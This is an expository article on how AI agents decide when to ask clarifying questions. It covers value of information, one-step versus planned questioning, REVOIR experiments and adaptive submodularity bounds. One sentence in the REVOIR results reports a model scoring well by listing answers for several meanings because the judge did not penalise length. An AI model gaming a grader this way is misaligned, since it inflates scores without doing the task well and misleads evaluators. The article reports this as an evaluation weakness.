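# Clarifying questions: asking the best one now or planning the whole sequence

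## What a clarifying question is worth

A clarifying question is one an agent asks before it acts, to find out what the user wants. Requests leave things out. Someone who tells a software assistant to book a flight to London has probably not mentioned a budget, a departure time or how many stops they will accept. The agent may book the wrong flight if it guesses, but asking about every detail uses up the time the user hoped to save. Statisticians and decision theorists worked out how to calculate this trade-off around 1960, for businesses deciding whether to pay for a market survey or a laboratory test. Researchers now apply the same calculations to agents built on large language models.

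Much of the disagreement is over how far ahead the agent should look. It can score each question separately, ask the best one, and repeat after each answer. Or it can plan a branching conversation, in which an early question may be useful mainly because of the later questions it sets up. Both approaches value a single answer in the same way.

### The model

The user's intent, θ, is what they actually want. The agent cannot observe θ, which stays fixed during the dialogue. Instead, it has a belief b, a probability distribution over the intents it considers possible. It also has a set of actions to choose from and a utility U(θ, a) that measures how well action a serves a user with intent θ. The agent can ask questions from a given set, where each question q has a list of possible answers y and a cost c(q).

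Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, uses this setup for systems that make decisions on a user's behalf. The hidden quantity is the user's entire utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use nearly the same structure for language-model agents, where the hidden quantity might be the features a shopper prefers or the illness causing a patient's symptoms.

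An answer changes the belief through Bayes' rule:

b_y(θ) = p(y | q, θ) · b(θ) / p(y | q)

Here b_y is the belief after answer y, and p(y | q, θ) is the probability that a user with intent θ would give that answer to question q. The denominator p(y | q) is the overall probability of y, averaged over the intents the agent thinks possible. Users misread questions and misjudge their own preferences, so p(y | q, θ) can fall between 0 and 1. Boutilier gives each type of question a fixed rate of false yeses and false noes.

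A language-model agent has to produce these numbers itself. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to write out a probability for each candidate intent and predict the user's reply under each one. They allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions to keep the list of replies short. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) keep a small set of plain-language hypotheses about the intent and have a model weight each by how well it fits the conversation so far.

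The cost c(q) covers the mental effort, time and computation that the question requires of the user or the system. Subtracting it from the quality of an action makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set such a scale by asking what the decision maker would trade. In their example, a scientist would make ten more observations to cut the squared error of an estimate by one unit, which is enough to put observations and errors on the same scale. Similarly, a question costs 1 if the user would barely be willing to accept the interruption for a result that is better by 1.

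### Expected value of information

If the agent acts at once, it should take the action with the highest expected utility under its current belief. The value of doing so is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

If it asks q first, it will hold one of the beliefs b_y and take whichever action is best then. The expected value of information, or EVOI, is the improvement it should expect:

EVOI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

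This is a gross figure. The net value of the question is EVOI(q) − c(q).

Suppose a user writes "send the report to Sam", and the address book holds a Sam Adler and a Sam Brandt. From earlier messages, the agent puts probability 0.7 on Adler and 0.3 on Brandt. Reaching the right person has a utility of 10, and reaching the wrong one has −10. Sending to Adler has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and sending to Brandt has −4, so V(b) = 4. If the agent asks "Which Sam?" and the user always answers correctly, the expected utility rises to 10, so the EVOI is 10 − 4 = 6. If asking the question reduces utility by 1, the net gain is 5, and the agent should ask.

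The 6 comes entirely from the answer "Brandt". Seven times in ten the user says "Adler", and the agent does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. The other three times the user says "Brandt", and the agent switches from an action worth −10 to one worth 10, so the average gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6. Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the value of information this way, as the increase in utility from learning a result and therefore altering a prior choice, averaged over the possible results. They called this preposterior analysis, because the analyst works out the best response to every possible result before running the experiment.

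It follows that EVOI cannot be negative. The beliefs the agent might hold after an answer average out to its current belief, so an agent that ignored the answer would still expect V(b), and one that uses the answer switches actions only when it expects to do better. EVOI is zero exactly when the action that is best now would remain best after every possible answer. If free evidence might change the final decision, waiting for it is strictly better than deciding now, which the notes *Sequential Decisions* present as a basic theorem of Bayesian expected utility theory. The argument assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Dong and colleagues instead have the language model estimate its belief anew after each imagined answer. Those beliefs need not average to the starting one, so the computed EVOI may be too high or even negative.

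The value of a question also has an upper limit. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who reveals an uncertain quantity for a fee. The most one should pay the clairvoyant is an upper bound on the value of any real investigation of that quantity. Howard compared the idea to the Carnot engine, the ideal machine against which engineers judge real ones. Raiffa and Schlaifer derived a similar limit from the expected loss of acting immediately, which spending on information should never exceed. In the Sam example that loss is 0.3 × 20, which is again 6, so no dialogue about the recipient, however well planned, is worthwhile if its expected cost is above 6.

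### Information that changes nothing

Many systems score questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ), which is zero when the agent is sure and largest when all intents are equally likely. Expected information gain, or EIG, is the expected fall in entropy:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y | q) · H(b_y)

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace the measure to Lindley (1956) and MacKay (1992). They object that it doesn't account for the task, so it can give a high score to a question whose answer doesn't affect what the agent should do.

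The Sam example shows that the two measures can rank questions very differently. Suppose the agent is also unsure whether the user wants the report sent for Thursday's meeting or just for Sam's files. The two purposes are equally likely whichever Sam the user means, and the agent would send the same file in the same way for either purpose. Asking about the purpose has an EIG of 1 bit, while asking "Which Sam?" has an EIG of 0.88 bits. An agent that maximizes information gain would therefore ask about the purpose first, even though the answer would have no value to it.

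The table varies the example. In the third row the agent has the extra option of holding the report back, which is worth 0.

| Question and stakes | Value of acting now | Expected value after the answer | EVOI | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which Sam?", wrong recipient worth −10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.88 |
| "Which Sam?", wrong recipient worth 9 | 9.7 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| "Which Sam?", wrong recipient worth −100, agent may hold the report | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.88 |
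| "Which Sam?", original stakes, user answers wrongly 1 time in 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.46 |
| "Which Sam?", original stakes, user answers wrongly 3 times in 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "What is it for?", original stakes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first three rows have the same belief and the same EIG. Only the stakes differ, and they determine whether the agent should ask. At a cost of 1, it should ask in the first and third rows and send the report without asking in the second. Dong and colleagues make this point against agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. The agent is 70 per cent confident in all three rows, so with a fixed threshold it would make the same choice in each and be wrong in at least one.

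The fifth row is less obvious, because the question is about the right thing and a user who errs three times in ten still provides some evidence. But the answer "Brandt" now only makes the two Sams equally likely, and the answer "Adler" confirms the existing plan. The agent therefore gains nothing by switching after either answer, even though its belief has changed.

Howard gave a business example of the same lesson. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit by 1/96, and learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, yet learning it is worth 27 times as much. Howard explains that a company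 that knows the rival bid can decide whether to win the contract by bidding just below it, while knowing its own cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money.

EIG can still be useful. If every wrong guess is equally bad and the agent's final action amounts to naming the intent, as in a guessing game, reducing uncertainty and improving the action are closely related, though not identical, as the fifth row shows. In open-ended tasks, an action can be partly right, so, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note, earning a high reward is no longer equivalent to discovering the intent.

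### From one question to a policy

Dong and colleagues give an algorithm based on EVOI. The agent lists some candidate questions and computes EVOI(q) − c(q) for each. If the highest result is positive, it asks that question, updates its belief and repeats the calculation. Otherwise, it stops and takes the best action under its current belief. This is the one-step rule, also called greedy or myopic. The agent may well ask several questions, but the rule is called one-step because the agent values each question as though it would have to act immediately after the answer.

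The alternative is to evaluate whole dialogues. A questioning policy specifies which question the agent asks or which action it takes after every possible history of answers. It can be drawn as a tree, with the first question at the root and a branch for each answer, leading to either another question or a final action. Raiffa and Schlaifer called this approach the sequential mode of analysis, in which the analyst considers whether a second experiment should follow if the first has a certain result. They set it aside because their book deals only with experiments that are easier to evaluate as a whole.

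Boutilier put questions and final decisions into a single set of available moves. A question leaves the user's intent as it was and changes only the belief, while a decision ends the process. The agent then needs no separate rule for when to stop, because stopping is one of the moves it compares. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the action it ends in, minus the expected total cost of the questions on the way. (The best policy satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, which belongs with the case for planning.)

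Following the one-step rule through every possible answer also produces a tree. Each question in that tree has a positive net value when the agent asks it, so by the agent's own estimates the tree is worth at least as much as acting immediately. In the Sam example it is also the best tree, because one reliable answer leaves nothing more to ask. In general, a better tree may exist, and the one-step rule can miss it through three kinds of error.

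1. Stopping too early. No remaining question is worth its cost alone, so the agent acts, although some sequence of questions would have repaid its total cost. Boutilier gives the extreme case: if no single answer can change the best decision, a one-step agent never tries to reduce its uncertainty at all. The questions responsible are complementary, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.
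2. Asking the wrong question first. The agent picks the question with the highest immediate score, when one with a lower score would have led to better follow-up questions. Boutilier puts this down to leaving the value of future questions out of the value of the present one.
3. Asking now what would be better asked later. The question beats acting without the answer, so the agent asks it, but waiting would have been better still. The agent might have learned more in the meantime, or found that it did not need to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues study one such case, in which the user can correct the agent after it acts. A comparison between asking now and acting now, with the action treated as final, leaves that possibility out.

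## The case for asking the best single question

Some researchers use the one-step rule even though their own papers describe these errors. To score a question, the agent only has to simulate the possible answers to it, not its own next question, the user's reply to that, or when the conversation would end. Once it gets the real answer, it discards the simulated ones and scores the remaining questions again, so a wrong guess about the user usually wastes one question. Systems built this way have also done well in tests, often after only two or three questions.

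### A medical interview in a few questions

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes an early system of this kind, which advises pregnant women on prenatal testing. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman weighs those outcomes. Doctors at the time recommended testing to every woman over 35, whatever her preferences.

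The system asks whether the woman would prefer a particular outcome for sure, or a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise. Her choice shows whether her utility for the outcome is above or below s. Interviewers traditionally repeat the question with different values of s until the person can't decide between the two options, then move on to the next outcome. With 108 outcomes in the model, that would take far too long. Chajewska and colleagues instead start from a probability distribution over utilities, estimated from other women's answers. The system then asks whichever question has the highest EVOI, so the next question is often about a different outcome.

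Since s can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many questions to score. But an answer is useful only if it helps the system choose between strategies. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, for any one outcome, the best s is always a value at which two strategies are equally good, so the system has a manageable number of questions to score.

They tested the system on utility functions recorded from 51 pregnant women, using four-fifths of them to estimate the distribution and the rest to test its advice. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the system asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. Its recommendations fell short of the best strategy by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the tighter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average shortfall dropped to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some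 individual losses were much larger, reaching 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the tighter one. The answers came from the records, so the test leaves out the mistakes that women make in a real interview.

The system keeps asking questions until the expected loss from recommending a strategy now falls below the threshold, even if no single question looks worthwhile. That expected loss is the upper limit on the value of information from the previous section, and it stays high while important uncertainty remains. This unusual stopping rule therefore gives some protection against stopping too early, but it doesn't help the system choose a question. If the answers were useful only in combination, every question would score zero and the system would have no basis for picking one.

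Chajewska and colleagues acknowledged that their measure is myopic. They said it was intractable to compute the full value, which accounts for all future questions and answers. Boutilier thought their model could easily be extended to look several questions ahead, but the system would have to do those calculations during the interview.

### The best question can also be the best offer

A shopping site can learn about a user's preferences by showing a few products and asking which one the user likes best. The display is also an offer, because the user may buy one of them. These purposes seem to conflict, because a good offer contains products the user will probably like, while an informative question might include odd products that divide users sharply.

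Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that when a system is choosing a single question, the set of k products that makes the best recommendation also makes the best question.

The value of a set of products as an offer is the expected utility of the product the user picks from it. Its value as a question is the expected utility of the product the system would recommend after seeing the pick, which can come from the whole catalogue. If the user picks correctly, the set's value as a question is at least its value as an offer, because the system can always recommend the product the user picked. If each product in a set is replaced with the one the system would recommend after the user picked it, the new set's value as an offer is at least the old set's value as a question. So no question can be worth more than the best offer.

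Suppose a traveller is equally likely to care only about price or only about speed. The cheapest flight is worth 10 to the first type and 0 to the second, and the fastest flight is worth the reverse. Two compromise flights, one suited to each type, are worth 6 to that type and 1 to the other. If the system shows the two compromises, the traveller's choice reveals their type, and the system can then recommend a flight worth 10. The pair is therefore worth 10 as a question but only 6 as an offer, where the traveller must take one of the flights shown. The replacement step swaps the compromises for the cheapest and fastest flights, a pair worth 10 both as a question and as an offer.

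This means the one-step rule takes much less computation, because the best offer is easier to find than the best question. With a catalogue of 506 products, an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best offer. A shortcut that repeats the replacement step until the set stops changing took 0.05 seconds, although it can settle on a set that isn't the best. The system also doesn't need separate phases for asking and recommending, because the user can stop at any time by accepting a product.

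For sets of at most k products, the result still holds when users sometimes choose wrongly, if each wrong product has the same small chance of being picked. If users are more likely to confuse products they value about equally, the best offer is still close to the best question. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) also gives a version for systems that have no probabilities and try to limit the worst possible loss.

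All of this applies to one question at a time, because the proof values a question by the recommendation the system would make straight after the answer. If the system will ask a second question, the best first display might be both a worse offer and a worse single question than another display. The 2011 paper's subtitle, "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!", is true only when questions are considered one at a time. The theorem provides a fast way to find the next question under the one-step rule, but it doesn't show that choosing every question this way produces a good series.

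### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most developed recent version of the one-step rule. They describe the conversation as an assistance game, in which the agent and the user want the same result but only the user knows what it is. REVOIR needs no training and gets all its estimates by prompting a language model. In their test on ambiguous questions, one turn goes as follows.

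1. The model reads the conversation and writes five hypotheses about the user's intent. If the user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, they might mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The model then scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts a reply and scores it against each hypothesis. The weighted average of these scores, minus the cost of the reply to the user, is the value of acting.
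3. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the answer of a user with each of the five intents, updates the hypotheses, drafts a new reply and scores that. The average score, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
4. If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it and starts again from the first step with the real answer. Otherwise, it sends its reply.

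This short lookahead requires 25 simulated answers per turn. If the model wrote five more questions after each simulated answer, looking two questions ahead would require 625 more (25 × 25). With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, REVOIR already used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), while a simpler prompting method used 2,600. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that exact planning is intractable and that existing planning algorithms can't handle intents and messages in ordinary language.

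There is a complication in the third step. EVOI can't be negative if the agent chooses from the same list of actions before and after the answer. But a language model drafts a new reply each time, and the new draft may happen to be worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking still improves the result, before costs, if the ideal gain from the answer is larger than

ε + (D − ε) · δ^K

Here K is the number of drafts and D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best reply. Suppose D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2. With one draft, the proof applies only if the ideal gain exceeds 0.24. With five drafts, the threshold falls to just over 0.05. REVOIR used one draft in the experiment on ambiguous questions, so the guarantee there depends heavily on how reliably the model writes a good reply.

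### Ambiguous questions and user corrections

For that experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each possible meaning. One language model played the user and another scored the final reply from 0 to 1. In one version, the user only answered questions and the agent's first reply was final, while in the other the user could also correct a reply that didn't answer the intended question.

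They compared REVOIR with several other methods. REIGN is the same system with EIG in place of EVOI. Entropy thresholding uses the same hypotheses and asks questions until the agent's uncertainty falls below a fixed level. ReAct prompts the model to reason in writing before each move and lets it decide when to ask. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The word budgets are the lengths of the longest messages the user will read and write without a penalty.

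| Method (words read / written) | Questions, reply final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections, user may correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR (100 / 50) | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR (200 / 100) | 3.95 | 0.544 | 3.07 | 0.562 |
| REVOIR (400 / 200) | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| REIGN (100 / 50) | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REIGN (200 / 100) | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
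| REIGN (400 / 200) | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Reply without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

The differences in correctness are small. The same model scored only 0.619 when it saw the reference answer and put it in its own words, so there was little room for improvement. REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. With the largest budget, when the reply was final, REIGN asked nine questions and did slightly worse than REVOIR with five or six, because it kept reducing its uncertainty after the replies had stopped improving. But REVOIR wasn't always the most correct. REIGN did best when the user could correct it, but it took about seven questions and corrections. When the reply was final, a majority vote over 20 ReAct samples reached 0.564, using more than three times as many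 tokens as REVOIR ever did.

The setting with corrections tests the third error from the previous section, asking now what would be better left until later. When corrections are possible, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. Suppose there are two hypotheses with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the right reply is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the reply is final, acting is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9. If the user can correct the reply, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Acting is then better because a question always subtracts 0.1, while a correction is needed only four times in ten. This example assumes that a wrong reply does no harm. An agent that might delete the wrong files would have to subtract that possible damage from the value of acting.

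REVOIR did change its behaviour in this way. At every budget except the smallest, its total number of questions and corrections fell when the user could correct it, while the total rose for every other method in the table that asked questions. The simulated user may have been too strict, though. People who read 18 of the conversations in which it rejected the reply would have accepted the reply in 10 of them.

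With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, REIGN and entropy thresholding came close to REVOIR's correctness when the reply was final, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Giving ReAct more reasoning effort didn't make up for the missing calculation. Above the low setting, ReAct asked very few questions and its replies improved little. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was an awkward exception. With more than minimal reasoning, it beat all the question-asking methods without asking anything, apparently by listing answers for several possible meanings. The judge didn't mark replies down for length, so listing several answers was an easy way to score well.

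Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also made the simulated user inattentive, so that one time in five it gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly". REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't include this behaviour, but REVOIR's final replies still scored highest for correctness among the methods tested, with both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. This supports the claim that a one-step agent can recover from a bad prediction, but an agent that plans several questions ahead can recover too, by replanning after each answer.

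### Household preferences

The second experiment used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of the user's preferences that the final result satisfies. A method may use some of the simulated users, called "seen" personas, for training or as examples. The others are kept for testing.

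REVOIR, with the seen personas as examples in its prompt, satisfied 58.8 per cent of preferences for seen personas and 56.0 per cent for unseen ones. ReflectionDPO, a model fine-tuned to ask questions in this household, reached 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also had the disadvantage of having to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

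The examples account for much of this. Without them, REVOIR scored 51.5 and 49.5 per cent, about the same as an agent that always asks, though it asked one-eleventh as many questions. Like the prenatal system, REVOIR works better with information about what other people tend to want. The results above also come from the best of several methods for updating its belief, which tracks separate parts of the user's preferences independently.

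Comparing REVOIR with the agent that always asks gives a rough check on whether REVOIR stopped too early. The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005, yet REVOIR stopped after relatively few. The other agent asked 11 times as many questions and did little or no better, so REVOIR probably lost little by not continuing as that agent did. But the agent that always asks doesn't plan its questions either, and a well-chosen sequence might have found preferences that both agents missed.

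### Adjusting to stakes and costs

The framework that Dong and colleagues published in January 2026 provides a separate test of the one-step rule. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. Two were guessing games, in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real patient's chat history, for a reward of 10. In the third, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, based on five earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". The competing methods asked no questions, asked a fixed number, let the agent decide when to stop, or stopped at a fixed level of confidence.

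In one pair of games, the one-step agent asked more questions when the stakes were higher. Each question carried the same penalty in both games, but a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly, although its confidence was only 55 per cent. In the diagnosis game, it asked thirteen questions and identified the right disease, whereas an agent with a 90 per cent confidence threshold would have stopped after nine with the wrong one.

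Dong and colleagues report that the one-step rule matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions. The next table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined score on the two guessing games as the penalty for each question rises. The competing methods had an advantage because the researchers tried nine settings and compared the rule with the best one at each penalty level.

| Cost per question | Best competing method | Its score | One-step rule |
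|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The last row is surprising, because a one-step agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that asks nothing. This agent must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' confidence predicted their accuracy less well in the diagnosis task than in the animal game.

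Results on the other tasks were mixed. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the rule scored 0.35 on flights after about one and a half questions on average, while the best fixed number of questions scored 0.32 after three or four. In the shopping task, the rule was roughly level with the best alternatives, and at a cost of 0.05 it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 for asking nothing. Even in the guessing games, at the lowest cost, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher with a long fixed list of questions (14.40) than with the rule (14.14).

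### The missing comparison

These experiments give good reasons to prefer the one-step rule to a confidence threshold, a fixed number of questions or letting the model decide when to ask. They don't show that looking one question ahead is better than looking several ahead, because neither group tested an agent that used EVOI to look several questions ahead. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between REVOIR and REIGN, but both look one question ahead and differ in how they define a good answer. To test the effect of planning, researchers would have to change only the lookahead depth and keep the hypotheses, candidate questions, simulated users and costs the same.

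The short conversations also can't show whether planning ahead would help. Two questions may usually be enough, which would leave little to plan. But a one-step agent would also stop after two questions if the third and fourth were useful only together, and the number of questions alone can't distinguish these cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call REVOIR's estimate "tractable but myopic" and list efficient multi-step estimates as future work.

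## When one-step questioning is provably close to optimal

If the agent's score has a property called adaptive submodularity, the answers to some questions never make another question more useful. An agent that always asks the best single question will then get, on average, at least 63 per cent of the score that the best possible plan could get with the same number of questions. Another theorem limits how many more questions this agent needs than the best plan does to reach a target score.

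### Diminishing returns

Suppose a company is placing temperature sensors in a building, and each sensor covers the area around it. A new sensor adds a lot when there are only a few others and less when there are many, because their areas overlap. Mathematicians call this submodularity. A function f that gives every set of items a value is submodular if

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B)

for every set A, every larger set B that contains A, and every item x outside B. It is monotone if adding an item never lowers the value. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that a simple greedy method works well for functions with both properties. If someone picks k items one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most, the result is worth at least 1 − 1/e of the best set of k items. Here e is the constant 2.718..., so the fraction is about 63 per cent.

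In a dialogue, the agent hears each answer before it chooses the next question, so it needs a questioning policy instead of a fixed set. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the theory to policies. In their notation, φ is the full list of answers that the user would give if asked everything, and ψ is the list of answers so far. The score f(S, φ) depends on the set S of questions asked and on the user's answers. After history ψ, the expected gain from asking q is

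Δ(q | ψ) = E[ f(S ∪ {q}, φ) − f(S, φ) | ψ ]

where S contains the questions already answered in ψ. The average is over all the users who would have given those answers, weighted by the agent's belief. The two properties then become:

- Adaptive monotonicity: Δ(q | ψ) ≥ 0 for every question and every possible history.
- Adaptive submodularity: Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ, and possibly more, and q is still unasked.

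Suppose a user wants one of eight equally likely reports. Each covers sales or costs, for this year or last year, in a short or full version. The score is the total probability of the reports the answers have ruled out. If the agent starts with "This year or last year?", the answer rules out four reports and the score rises by 0.5. If it has already asked "Sales or costs?", only four reports are left, and the same question rules out two of them, for a gain of 0.25.

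The same holds when the split is uneven. Let a be the total probability of the remaining intents for which the user would answer yes, and b the total for no. The user says yes with probability a/(a + b), which removes b, and no with probability b/(a + b), which removes a. The expected gain is 2ab/(a + b). This increases with both a and b, and further answers can only make a and b smaller, so the gain can never rise. Golovin and Krause prove the same for questions with more than two answers.

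Diminishing returns for each user separately are not enough. Suppose the agent earns a point for every yes, and the user is equally likely to say yes to everything or no to everything. For either type of user, each question adds the same amount whatever the agent has already asked. But the agent doesn't know which type it has, so a question is worth half a point on average before any answers and a full point after one yes.

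This is an easy mistake to make. Golovin and Krause had to withdraw one of their claims, about a company that gives free products to people who may then persuade their friends to buy. If Ann will almost certainly persuade Ben, giving Ben a free product adds very little, but once the company sees that Ann has failed to persuade him, giving him one adds a whole customer.

### A fixed number of questions

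The first theorem applies when the score is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular under the agent's belief, and every question costs the same. If the one-step rule asks ℓ questions and the best policy asks at most k, then

expected score of the one-step rule ≥ (1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) × expected score of the best policy

A one-step rule that asks as many questions as the best policy is guaranteed at least 63 per cent of that policy's value. If it asks twice as many, the guarantee rises to 86 per cent.

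The proof compares the agent's next gain with everything it still has left to gain.

1. Let OPT be the expected score of the best policy with k questions. Suppose the agent has asked a few questions and now runs the best policy from the beginning, as if it had heard nothing. It ends up with all the answers that the best policy would have collected, plus its own. By adaptive monotonicity, its expected score is at least OPT.
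2. When the agent reaches a question in that policy, it already has the answers in its history ψ, and perhaps others. By adaptive submodularity, the question's expected gain is no more than it would be if the agent asked it straight after ψ. The policy asks at most k questions, so its total gain is at most k times the best single gain available now.
3. The best single question therefore closes, on average, at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. After k questions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is always less than 1/e, or 37 per cent.

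The second step would fail for complementary questions, because their combined gain could be more than k times the best single gain. The third step also gives a slightly stronger guarantee for short dialogues, 75 per cent for two questions and 70 per cent for three, which falls towards 63 per cent as the dialogue gets longer.

Golovin and Krause point out that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can be guaranteed to achieve more than 63 per cent on every problem of this kind, even if it looks further ahead. A planner may still do much better on a particular problem.

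The theorem also allows for some error, which matters if a language model estimates the gains. If each chosen question is within ε of the best available gain, the agent loses at most another ℓε. With five questions and an error of 0.02 in each, the extra loss is at most 0.1. Errors in the belief can do more damage. If every probability in the belief could be half or double the true one, the chosen question might have only a quarter of the best gain, and the guarantee falls to 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22 per cent.

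The second step of the proof is also useful during the dialogue. The agent can add up the k largest expected gains from single questions to get an upper limit on what any plan of k more questions could add on average. If the three best remaining questions have expected gains of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, no three-question plan can add more than 0.09 on average, so there is little reason to search for one. Golovin and Krause calculated these limits for networks of temperature and traffic sensors and found them tighter than those from the general theorem.

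Adaptive submodularity also reduces the calculation needed. Because gains never rise, a question's old score is an upper limit on its current one. The agent can recalculate scores from the highest old score down and stop once a new score beats every remaining old score. In the sensor experiments, this cut the number of calculations by a factor of 3.5 to 7 for 46 temperature sensors and 30 to 38 for 357 traffic sensors. A system like REVOIR, which simulates several answers to score each question, could avoid many language-model calls with this shortcut. But if its score were not adaptively submodular, the shortcut could miss a question that had just become valuable.

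### The cost of reaching a target

Sometimes the agent has to keep asking until it reaches a target score Q, which every user's answers would eventually reach, and the aim is to minimize the total cost. Let η be a number such that any score above Q − η must equal Q. If the score goes up in whole points, η is 1. The one-step rule now picks the question with the highest expected gain per unit of cost.

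Golovin and Krause originally claimed that its average cost is at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times the lowest possible. Nan and Saligrama found an error in the proof in 2017. The corrected paper squares the factor, to (1 + ln(Q/η))², and needs stronger conditions. No possible answer may lower the expected score. The score must also satisfy a stronger form of adaptive submodularity, which holds if returns also diminish for each φ separately. The agent must also be able to tell from the answers that it has reached the target. Without this condition, the bound also depends on the probability of the least likely φ. Golovin and Krause left open whether their original bound is true.

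Two later papers removed the square. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that, with equally costly questions, the one-step rule asks at most

(C + 1) · ln(nQ/η) + 1

questions on average, where C is the lowest possible average and n is the number of questions available. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed the dependence on n and proved a factor of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)), even when questions have different costs. Their definition of a score is slightly narrower, because it can depend only on the answers the agent has already heard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below ln Q in general, so only the constant 4 is left to improve.

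Al-Thani and colleagues also studied the average squared cost, which gives more weight to the occasional very long dialogue. The same one-step rule comes within a factor of 27(1 + ln(Q/η))² of the best policy for this measure, so the agent doesn't need to know which average matters to the user.

### Generalized binary search

These bounds apply directly to identifying an intent. Suppose the user has a maximum price in mind, somewhere between £1 and £1,000. The agent can ask whether it is above £500, keep halving the remaining range, and find the price in about ten questions. Generalized binary search extends this to any list of yes/no questions, even when no question splits the intents exactly in half. The agent asks the question for which yes and no are closest to equally likely, removes the intents that the answer rules out, and repeats.

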